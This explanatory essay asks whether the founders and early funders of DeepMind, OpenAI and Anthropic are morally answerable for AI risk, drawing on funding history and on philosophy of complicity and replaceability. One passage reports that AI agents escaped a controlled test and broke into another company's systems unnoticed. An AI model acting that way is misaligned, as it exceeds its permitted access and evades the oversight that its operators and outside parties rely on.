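# Whether founders and early funders of AI labs are responsible for the risks their projects later create

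## Who started and paid for the AI labs, and what responsibility can mean

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world, each began as a small research laboratory. Several of their founders and early funders thought that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, and they hoped to make that less likely. The labs have since become rivals, and some of the same people now say that the rivalry is itself a danger. Critics, colleagues and the people concerned dispute whether these founders and funders are answerable for it. They disagree about the facts, and they also mean different things by "responsible".

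Here, a founder is a person who started an AI lab or recruited its first staff. An early funder is a donor or investor who paid for a lab before it was commercially important. Some people are both.

### The three labs and their first money

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, started DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can, when few investors cared about AI. Fear of AGI was part of the project from the start. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, a journalist who has written a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, tells Yascha Mounk that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on safety.

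Their first large investment came through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, and that Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed to put in £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million. Yudkowsky now argues that nobody should build the kind of machines the company intended to build.

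The next investor was Elon Musk, who met Hassabis in 2012 and showed him round the factory of his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve humanity if disaster struck Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of disasters. According to Walter Isaacson's account in Readly's *The control key* (2023), Musk thought about this in silence for almost a minute and soon afterwards invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor what it was doing.

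Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, played a small part in funding DeepMind. Yudkowsky had won him over in 2009, in a four-hour conversation at a San Francisco airport restaurant. Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds but not its first, and ended with about 1% of the company. Tallinn has corrected writers who paired him with Thiel as the men who funded DeepMind. He did have a seat on the company's board, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023).

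None of these investors kept a stake in the company for long. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history posted on the forum LessWrong. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Metz and colleagues put Google's offer at $650 million, while Sherwood News' *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's CEO and founder, was also an early Anthropic* gives a reported price of about $400 million. The founders set two conditions: no military use of their technology, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. Facebook had offered more money but refused the conditions. Musk lost his shares in the sale and was unhappy about it, though he made a profit.

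OpenAI grew out of that loss and a quarrel between Musk and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, the two argued late into the night over whether intelligent machines would destroy humanity and whether it would matter if they did. A few weeks later Musk dined with Sam Altman, who ran a programme for start-ups, and several researchers. By the end of the year they had founded OpenAI as a non-profit. Musk donated $38 million to it in its early years, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026). The founders came to think they needed a profit-making arm, and Musk wanted control of it. The others refused. He left the board in 2018 and later sued.

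The other notable gift came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that treats AI as one of several possible causes of global catastrophe. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, spread equally over three years, chiefly to gain a say in the lab's decisions on safety. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) discloses that the OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei was a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

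The Amodeis left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah, and the seven launched Anthropic in January 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *From OpenAI Rebels to $171 Billion Fortunes* (2026). Tallinn led the $124 million Series A, a company's first large round of outside investment. Anthropic's announcement listed the other participants as James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook), the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt "and others". Some later reports say Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, but the company named him personally. Hassabis was also an early investor, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by Sherwood News, though his stake stayed secret for years.

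Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's next round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Tallinn took part again, as Anthropic announced at the time. FTX invested $500 million, about four times the entire Series A, but it bought non-voting shares, which gave it no say in how the company was run. FTX then collapsed, and in 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold the stake for about $1.3 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*.

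| Lab | Early funder | Date | Sum | Influence that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Peter Thiel and his firm | 2010 | £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) | First major investor |
| DeepMind | Elon Musk | About 2012 | $5 million | Ended with the sale to Google |
| DeepMind | Jaan Tallinn's fund | Second and third rounds | About 1% of the company | Board seat for Tallinn |
| OpenAI | Elon Musk | Early years | $38 million, donated | Board seat until 2018 |
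| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | 2017 | $30 million over three years | Board seat for Karnofsky |
| Anthropic | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz and others | 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn took no board seat |
| Anthropic | FTX | 2022 | $500 million | None: non-voting shares |

These sums were small compared with later investments. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in 2023 Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. Microsoft's investment is a borderline case of early funding, since it came three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Amazon and Google investments came much too late to count as early.

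### A chain of distrust

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each started their lab partly because they did not trust an existing lab with the technology. Mallaby calls this "a competitive safety thing." By his account, Musk and Altman talked in 2015 about being more responsible than DeepMind, and the Anthropic group then thought they would be more responsible than OpenAI. He sees the same pattern in xAI, which Musk started later.

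That is broadly right, though the motives were mixed. Musk feared Page's cheerful view of a future in which machines might win, but he was also angry at having lost DeepMind. Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI's co-founders thought no single person should control AGI, and by then the person they had in mind was Musk. Anthropic's founders have said they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. Metz and colleagues, citing people familiar with the matter, report that Dario Amodei also disliked the commercial turn that came with Microsoft's money, and that he and other researchers went to OpenAI's board to try to push Altman out and left after they failed. Hassabis's stake in Anthropic fits this account less well, because he was the head of one lab and helped pay for a competitor.

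People who were afraid of what one AI lab might do responded by setting up another. Even if the founders sincerely intended to make the field more careful, and even if they succeeded, they might also have caused acceleration, meaning that more powerful AI systems arrive sooner.

### What has gone wrong, and what people fear

By the autumn of 2026, some of what these people feared had happened, though not the catastrophe. The labs' AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, had reached outside systems without permission. The Cyprus Mail reported in September that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company, and that neither company noticed at first. OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed further break-ins, most of them months old. One Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that the labs were gambling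 with people's lives, another put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent, and the heads of several labs called for slower development. People have also misused the systems. Mallaby describes a mass hack of electoral records in Mexico in which the attackers relied on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Extinction remains a contested prediction, and President Trump has called the alarm a hoax. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the filing for its stock-market launch that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks without proper safeguards.

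Anthropic's IPO on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At the offer price, each of the seven founders held shares worth about $20 billion. The founders, whose responsibility is in question, have therefore become very rich, at least on paper, from the technology they feared.

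### Five senses of "responsible"

To ask whether a founder or funder is responsible for all this is to run at least five questions together.

One sense of responsibility is causal. A person is responsible in this sense if something he did helps explain what happened, as Yudkowsky's introduction helps explain how DeepMind got its first money. This doesn't imply fault, since a storm can be responsible for a flood in the same sense. It also doesn't imply that the person made much difference, because the same result might have come about another way. An act's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act, and it can be close to zero even when the act was clearly a cause.

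Blame requires more than a causal link. To blame someone is to hold that he acted wrongly and without a good enough excuse, so it matters what he knew, what he was trying to do and what else he could have done. Someone can be to blame even if no disaster follows. People who shared the road with a drunk driver can complain that he endangered them, even if he got home without hurting anyone. If they can, then a founder might be to blame for a risk that never causes harm, and critics of the labs need not wait for a catastrophe to make their case.

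Owing repair is a different kind of responsibility, because people can owe it for acts they were right to do. A woman who drives across a farmer's crops to get an injured child to hospital has nothing to be ashamed of, but many would say she should pay for the crops. Some would go further and say that anyone who profits from a danger owes something to the people who have to live with it, even if he did nothing wrong. This second claim is more disputable, and in the case of the labs, a lot of money depends on it.

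Legal liability depends on what a court will enforce, and it does not always match blame. An employer may have to pay for a worker's carelessness even if she chose and trained the worker well, and someone can behave disgracefully without breaking any law.

Responsibility can also mean a duty to act now. Unlike blame and repair, which concern something already done, this duty can fall on a person who had no part in creating the danger, such as the one passer-by who can reach a drowning child. But it falls only on those who can do something. FTX's money helped Anthropic grow, but FTX no longer has a stake through which to influence the company.

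There is little doubt that Tallinn is partly responsible, in the causal sense, for Anthropic's early growth, since he led its first large round and joined the second. He invested about $60 million in all, according to *Forbes* estimates cited in CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. It is less clear how much difference the money made, because other investors might have supplied it.

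Tallinn was aware of the danger, and told Semafor that he had mixed feelings about Anthropic because he welcomed a lab devoted to safety but also saw another lab as "proliferation". Knowingly taking a risk may still be justified if it is meant to reduce a larger one, and Tallinn says he wanted to displace investors who did not care. People could accept every figure in the table above and still disagree about whether he is to blame.

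The law is clearer, since a shareholder ordinarily risks only what he paid for his shares and is not liable for harm the company does. Tallinn also declined a seat on Anthropic's board, so he did not take on a director's legal duties there. At DeepMind he owned a very small share of the company but sat on its board. His part in Anthropic therefore weighs more if responsibility depends on money invested, while his part in DeepMind may weigh more if it depends on formal authority.

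Whether Jaan Tallinn has made repair is harder to settle. At the offer price, his stake in Anthropic was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he invested, although he cannot sell it for some months after the launch. ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel* cites his own published list of donations, which shows about $170 million given to work on AI safety. Those gifts would count as repair only if he owed something, and he might have made them anyway, since he was supporting such work before Anthropic existed.

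The case for a duty to act now is much stronger, and it does not depend on who is to blame. Tallinn believes that the labs are racing to build something that could destroy humanity. He has a fortune, and politicians and journalists listen to him. He has less power inside Anthropic than his early role might suggest, because its founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a special class of shares. He can act mostly outside the company, and he has been doing so. In September 2026 he spent a week at the United Nations General Assembly in New York, explaining the risks of the technology he had helped to pay for.

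## The case that founders and early funders are answerable

Someone could agree that Tallinn is doing his duty now and still think that he has a good deal to answer for. The same goes for the other people who feared AI and then helped to start or pay for the labs. To be answerable is to owe others an account of what one did, and to be open to blame if the account is not good enough. The best argument that founders and early funders are answerable goes like this:

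1. They gave work, money or their good name to a company that set out to build AGI or something close to it.
2. They did this freely, and they believed that such a machine might kill a great many people, perhaps everyone.
3. Nearly all the people at risk had no say in the matter.
4. It is wrong to put people at grave risk without their agreement, unless one has a good enough justification.
5. Whoever knowingly contributes to a wrong has to answer for it, even if others would have managed without him.
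6. So founders and early funders have to answer for the risk, and they are to blame unless they can justify what they did.

The argument's factual claims are mostly true. DeepMind and OpenAI wanted AGI from the start. Anthropic fits less clearly, because it presented itself as a place for safety research. Several of the founders and funders got involved because they feared AGI, and nobody consulted the public before starting a lab.

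People inside the labs now describe the danger in much the same terms as the critics. Of the two Anthropic employees mentioned earlier, Jacob Coxon was the one who resigned. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes a response in which Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed with Coxon. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was for the next decade alone. These statements aren't evidence of what a founder believed in 2015 or an investor in 2021, but they make it hard for anyone now at Anthropic to say that only outsiders believe in the risk.

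The moral claims are more open to dispute, and the one about contributing to a wrong matters most for the funders.

### Complicity without a decisive contribution

If building AGI is wrong, the founders and their staff do the wrong. A funder, who builds nothing, is at most complicit, meaning that he has knowingly contributed to something others carry out. He might reply that his contribution was too small to matter, or that somebody else would have paid. Philosophers have written a lot about such replies, often using war as the example.

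In *Complicitous Accountability*, Christopher Kutz (2000) uses the example of the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which he takes to have had no military value. About 8,000 airmen took part. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, puts civilian deaths at 35,000, though historians now think the number was lower. There were so many aircraft that the firestorm would have been just as bad if any one airman had stayed behind. If responsibility depended on making a difference, no ordinary airman would be responsible for Dresden.

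Kutz rejects that conclusion. He holds that a person who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference he makes himself. As Levine explains it, an airman has a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa does not. There would be something wrong with an airman who shrugged it off because the death toll would have been the same without him. But taking part establishes only that the airman is accountable in some form. Kutz thinks the form depends on the airman's relationship to the victims and to the others involved.

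If we judge Tallinn or Open Philanthropy as we would the airman, the size of their contribution is not a complete defence. But the funders have a better defence than the airmen, who intended the wrong itself, the bombing of a city. The funders meant to help people build AI carefully, and the danger was a side effect they hoped to keep small. Kutz's principle covers them only if building AGI is wrong even when people try to do it carefully, or if those who join a project are also accountable for the dangers they can foresee.

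The legal philosopher John Gardner disputes that a person can be complicit without making a difference. He holds that accomplices make a difference through the people they help, by changing what those people bring about. On his view, it matters a great deal whether the founders would have done the same things without a given funder.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, take a position in between, asking whether an act might have made the difference, given what people could reasonably expect beforehand. A back-up assassin who fires in case the first assassin's gun jams is complicit even if the first shot kills and hers changes nothing, because the gun could have jammed. An early investor is in a similar position if there was a real chance that the other investors would drop out.

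This seems the most reasonable of the three views. It doesn't excuse a funder merely because another investor he knew nothing about was waiting to invest. Unlike a bare threshold, it also allows some contributions to matter more than others.

### A donor, an investor and a founder

Lepora and Goodin also give a formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves, based on how bad the wrong is, how far the accomplice is responsible for his own act, how much he contributed, and how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. This blame is pro tanto, meaning that it counts against him but other considerations may outweigh it. If building AGI in a private company is wrong, then under this formula a donor such as Open Philanthropy, a Series A investor such as Tallinn and a founder such as Dario Amodei would deserve different amounts of blame.

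The first consideration is how essential each of them was. An act is definitely essential if the wrong could not have happened without it. Few acts are like that, so Lepora and Goodin also define an act's centrality as the share of the possible ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the act is necessary. If Anthropic could have found its first money in ten equally likely ways, and needed Tallinn in only one of them, his centrality would be one tenth. (The numbers are invented, and the true figure is in dispute.) The same calculation would apply to Open Philanthropy's grant. It doesn't apply to Amodei in the same way, because the supposed wrong consists of starting and running the company. Lepora and Goodin would class him as a co-principal, who does the wrong himself, and they think that is worse than complicity, other things being equal.

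How close a contribution is to a wrong depends on how many chance events and choices come between them. Open Philanthropy made its grant more than five years before ChatGPT, and Microsoft's investment and many decisions by Altman and his staff came in between. Tallinn invested about two years before Anthropic released its first chatbot. Amodei still runs the company, so very little stands between his decisions and what it does. Lepora and Goodin add that an early act can weigh more if nobody can undo it. Early funding can't be undone. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares, but Anthropic had already had the use of the $500 million.

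An accomplice is responsible only if he acts voluntarily, knows that he is contributing, and either knows that what he is contributing to is wrong or is at fault for not knowing. Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Amodei all acted voluntarily. It is less certain what investors thought they were contributing to. A commenter on LessWrong has reported that Moskovitz, who invested alongside Tallinn, believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the most capable AI. Some Anthropic employees told the commenter that the company had never made such a commitment. If the report is right, Moskovitz misunderstood what he was funding.

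It is even harder to show that a funder knew the project was wrong. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that general support for OpenAI would probably do good even apart from the partnership, so it did not think it was funding something wrong. A critic has to show that Open Philanthropy should have known better, which depends partly on what warnings it had.

Purpose also matters, as does the part each played in making the plan. Amodei helped to make the plan and wanted it to succeed. Tallinn was closer to what Lepora and Goodin call a plan-taker, someone who goes along with a plan others made, since he took no board seat and had mixed feelings about the company's existence. Open Philanthropy asked for a board seat to influence the plan. Taken literally, the planning test makes it more complicit than Tallinn, which is odd because it wanted the seat to make OpenAI safer. It would be fairer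 to count a planning role against someone only for the parts of the plan they supported or could have stopped.

Amodei is therefore the most answerable on nearly every factor. Neither Open Philanthropy, the donor, nor Tallinn, the investor, is clearly more answerable than the other. Open Philanthropy obtained more influence, but Tallinn acted later, when it was easier to see that a laboratory founded for safety could turn commercial.

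### When the most optimistic person decides

So far this section has covered founders and funders individually. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises only when several people could each start the same thing.

Imagine five people who are each considering whether to start a project. All five care only about the common good, and each will go ahead if she thinks the project would do more good than harm. In fact it would do harm, and its true value is −1 on some scale. Each person's estimate contains a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To get the decision wrong, a person has to overestimate the value by more than 1, and the probability of that is about 16 per cent. Taken singly, they are fairly reliable. But the project goes ahead if even one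 of them gets it wrong. If p is the chance that one person errs, the chance P that at least one of N people errs is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of five people independently has a 16 per cent chance of going ahead with a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is about 58 per cent. With ten people it is over 80 per cent. So the project will probably happen even though nobody in the group is selfish or biased in their judgement. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

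People who know they are in this position can reduce the risk of a mistaken start by sharing what they know or holding a vote. In the example, a majority of the five would favour the project only about 3 per cent of the time. If they can't communicate, each can require a higher estimate of the project's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, on certain assumptions about how good projects tend to be, each of four people should go ahead only if her estimate is above 1. For a project worth −1, this rule lowers the chance of a mistaken start from about 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

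One of their historical cases resembles the founding of the labs. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. The founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, also acted out of fear of what somebody else would do with the technology first.

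The curse also helps explain why refusing did so little. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, has said he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought made catastrophe more likely, but people who thought better of Anthropic invested anyway.

In the model, however, a project's value does not depend on who undertakes it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought it did, because they believed they would be more careful than the people already building AI. The model therefore doesn't cover them, but this does little to weaken the case against them. Each founder had to estimate how trustworthy they and their colleagues would be with a great deal of money and power. People can overestimate that as easily as anything else, and those with the highest opinion of their own group are the most likely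 to found a lab.

A better objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might well be worse off if people had always deferred to their peers, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better, and that past scholars were perhaps too deferential for other reasons. A simpler answer for AI is that humanity survived every past mistake by bold individuals, so their record is a poor guide to a project that might kill everyone.

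The unilateralist's curse strengthens the case against founders and funders because it implies that good intentions and ordinary care were not enough. Someone who knew that thoughtful people disagreed, and that any of them could go ahead alone, had reason to distrust their own optimism. Tallinn says he discussed the Anthropic investment with Yudkowsky around the time he made it, which is to his credit. But he could have consulted a doubter without requiring a stronger case for investing, and it is hard to tell from outside whether he required one.

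### Two accusations from people who worry about AI

The two fullest statements of the charge have come from people who work on AI safety. One is about a funder and the other is about founders.

Stephen Fowler criticised Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant in a 2024 LessWrong post. He argued that OpenAI was plainly putting more powerful AI ahead of safety, and that anyone should have expected this because people and companies rarely turn down huge profits. He added that decision-makers who face no consequences for terrible decisions have no incentive to make good ones, so he wanted independent outsiders to re-examine every major decision the people behind the grant had helped make. He named Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

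Fowler complained that the grant seemed to have bought little influence, since the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. Fowler also objected that the grant made OpenAI look safer than it was, encouraged people to work there, and directly funded an organisation that was trying to build AGI. To show that the sum mattered, Fowler cited OpenAI's 2017 spending on cloud computing, which was $7.9 million, or a quarter of its expenses. At that level of spending, a grant of $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of OpenAI's expenses.

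One commenter pointed out in reply that Open Philanthropy had justified the grant mainly by the partnership, so Fowler could not refute that justification just by showing that OpenAI had turned out badly. The commenter added that when the board dismissed Altman, betting odds implied a substantial chance that he would stay out, which would have made the board seat look very valuable. Others thought the real mistake was losing the seat later. Some objected to talk of repercussions before anyone had investigated, arguing that people who expect punishment hide their errors. Fowler conceded that he had not explained his reasons properly.

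He has a point about accountability, though his critics are right that a bad result does not prove a bad decision. A company can run an inquiry without assigning blame because its managers can still make people change how they work. Nobody has that power over a large private donor, so the donor can make the same mistake again.

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, went further in a 2025 LessWrong post. He called the researchers who founded Anthropic "moderate accelerationists", meaning that they had sped up AI while offering safety as the reason. His main evidence predates Anthropic. Dario Amodei helped to lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In January 2020 Amodei, Kaplan, Brown and McCandlish, four of the seven people who later founded Anthropic, co-authored a paper on how such models improve with more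 data, computing power and size. Ellen thinks the paper showed competitors what to do next, and that people who wanted time to work on safety had no good reason to publish it.

He also accuses Anthropic of competing on capability after telling supporters that it would be careful, of lobbying against parts of a California safety bill, and of seeking military contracts. But he mainly criticizes the group for enlarging the GPT models so fast and for founding a competitor. He argues that each act brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing the group did later could make up for it. He compares the group to a conservator who snaps the handles off Roman vases, says he is learning how to protect them, and then asks for money for a project that puts vase safety first.

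Ellen admits that he leaves out much of the good that Anthropic's staff have done. He now calls supporting the group when it started Anthropic a mistake, but grants that it seemed at the time to offer a way for careful people to work on the most capable models. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that the essay was one-sided. Another reader argued that if people who worry about AI refuse to build it, only people who don't worry will build it. Tallinn replied mainly that Anthropic would have found the money without him.

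The weakest part of Ellen's case is the size of the effect. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and his claims about damage that nobody could make up for depend on some such figure. The charge of inconsistency does not, because it rests on the fact that people who believed the world needed more time published a method for going faster. They owe an explanation for that whether the world lost five years or five months.

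### Whether a risk wrongs anyone before it does harm

Someone accused of endangering humanity can reply that humanity has survived. On a common definition, an event harms a person only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A person who is unknowingly exposed to a risk and escapes unhurt does not seem worse off, so it is not obvious what complaint they have.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek (2024), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, thinks that lawyers and philosophers debate which risks are careless but take for granted that putting others at risk needs a justification at all. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he requires any account of why risking is wrong to apply even when no injury follows, and to do so without appealing to the victim's fear or distress. His answer appeals to autonomy. If someone hides traps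 in a field that you cross every day, you may never step on one, but he has taken away your safe way across without asking.

Other philosophers doubt that this is a harm, because you crossed the field as you meant to and your life went no worse. They may be right, but the man with the traps still treated you wrongly, and that is enough for the case against founders and funders.

The harder problem is that everyone puts others at risk. Anyone who drives to work slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die, without the stranger's consent. People tolerate this because the risk is small, most of them drive or benefit from driving, and public authorities set the rules. If Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near right, a private attempt to build AGI is much harder to justify this way, because the risk is enormous, it falls on people who will never use the product, and hardly any public rules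 dealt with it in 2010, 2015 and 2021. The general benefits could be enormous too, but a surgeon needs a conscious patient's consent even for an operation that would probably help.

This argument applies more strongly to the founders of a working lab than to an early funder. DeepMind's first £1.4 million paid for a small group of researchers who would need years, and far more money, before they could build anything dangerous, so it did not by itself endanger anyone. An early funder helped create the conditions in which others might later impose a risk. He needs a justification for that if he saw where the project was heading, but it is less serious than laying the traps.

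### Whether there is a wrong to be complicit in

Building AI was and is legal, and governments have encouraged it. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, the blame for complicity depends on how bad the wrong is. If the founders did nothing wrong, a funder cannot be complicit, no matter how much he gave or how well he understood what they were doing.

Founders and early funders may be answerable even if they broke no law, since plenty of legal conduct is wrong. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply Lepora and Goodin's ideas to fertility clinics that sell patients expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. They conclude that a doctor who provides such treatments, in a clinic that pushes them on everyone, is complicit and has a moral case to answer, even though the conduct falls short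 of negligence or misconduct.

But Stanbury and colleagues set aside treatments about which informed people can reasonably disagree. They think people have to argue about whether such a practice is bad before they can usefully ask who shares responsibility for it. A defender of the labs could say that AI belongs in this category, because serious people disagree about how dangerous it is and whether a careful lab makes things better or worse. Calling the funders complicit would then assume an answer to the question in dispute.

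The defender can ask what exactly the wrong was. It could be building AGI at all, which the founders intended and the funders knowingly paid for, but many people deny that this is wrong. Almost everyone agrees that recklessness is wrong, such as racing competitors or releasing systems too soon, but the early funders did not intend it, and several of them gave money in the hope of preventing it. An accuser who switches between these charges can make it look as if a funder intended something clearly wrong, though neither charge alone shows that.

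This is a good reply for a funder who thinks that building AGI is acceptable if people do it carefully. It works less well for one who thinks that nobody should be building it, or that each new lab makes the danger worse. Such a funder can't appeal to reasonable disagreement about whether the project is wrong, because he agrees with his accusers that it is. Tallinn comes close to this position, because he saw Anthropic as "proliferation" when he spoke to Semafor about his investment. He can still say that he was choosing the lesser evil, but he would then be accepting that the investment needs a justification.

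## The reply that someone else would have done it

Tallinn told Ellen that Anthropic would have found the money without him. If so, his investment changed very little, which leaves him little to justify and no need to show that Anthropic was the lesser evil. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, has called this argument "the normal excuse". It depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing if a given person had not.

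Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the facts are as Tallinn describes them. The excuse then goes like this:

1. An act is wrong only so far as it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
2. If this founder or funder had stayed out, someone else would have stepped in, and an equally dangerous lab would have existed just as soon.
3. So his taking part made things hardly any worse.
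4. So he did hardly anything wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to deny either that responsibility depends only on the difference an act makes, or that a replacement would have led to the same outcome.

### The weapons scientist

The classic discussion of this reply is the British philosopher Jonathan Glover's essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover points out that this would excuse almost anything, since there is always someone willing to work as a hired killer or to supervise a gas chamber. Yet he finds the excuse very hard to refute, especially for people who, like him, judge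 acts by their consequences.

Glover first deals with a weaker excuse, that one's contribution was too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty about doing this, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit noticeably harms anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person has done his fraction of it. An election is different because a candidate either wins or loses, so one more vote for a candidate who is winning easily doesn't change the result.

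A lab may need some minimum sum to open, but every extra million after that buys more staff and computing power. So an investor with about 1% of DeepMind, as Tallinn's fund had, can't excuse himself just because his share was small, though he can still argue that someone else would have bought it.

People often answer this reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks that answer fails. A scientist who uses the reply to defend working on weapons is proposing that scientists take such jobs when someone equally able would otherwise take them. If they all did that, there would be about as many weapons as before, whereas it would be terrible if every scientist worked on weapons.

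Glover himself argues that a scientist's refusal changes things even if someone else takes the job. The scientist can do something useful instead, which the other applicants might not have done. His refusal may also make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, whereas an applicant who lost the job to him would only have complained about the job market. He can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job while disapproving of it, he may have to lie about his views every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover adds that such effects can build on themselves, as when each person who sells a falling currency makes others more eager to sell.

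The effect on other people's opinions matters most in the case of the labs. An investor known for fearing AI vouches for a lab in a way that an ordinary venture capitalist can't, and this was one of Wei Dai's reasons for not investing in Anthropic. Another investor could have supplied Tallinn's money but perhaps not his reputation. Glover makes a similar point about the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose refusal to go along with something could have had an enormous effect when most people's would not.

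But he admits that this answer sometimes fails. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family to feed and can find no other work, the side effects may favour taking the job.

### George's integrity

Bernard Williams thought that this way of deciding leaves out a person's own commitments. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) retells his best-known example, in which a chemical weapons factory offers a job to George, who is deeply opposed to such weapons. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will do it with far more zeal, so refusing would make things worse even by George's own standards. Williams held that George's commitments still give him a strong reason to refuse. It matters to George whether he makes the weapons himself, and not only how many there are.

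Glover discusses a similar idea, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that a brave man refuses to take part in lies, even if he can't stop them from ruling the world. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in a wrong. He recalls Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover grants that we often admire people who refuse, but he thinks we can still believe they chose wrongly.

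Williams thought that integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth, who would have died anyway. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot, but complained that utilitarians, who judge an act only by the total good it does, find the decision too easy.

Integrity is a problem for only some funders. Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI but funds a lab that is trying to is in much the same position as George would be if he took the job. He is helping to do what he believes nobody should do, even if others were willing to fund the lab. Someone who thinks careful people should build AGI does not betray his beliefs by funding people he considers careful.

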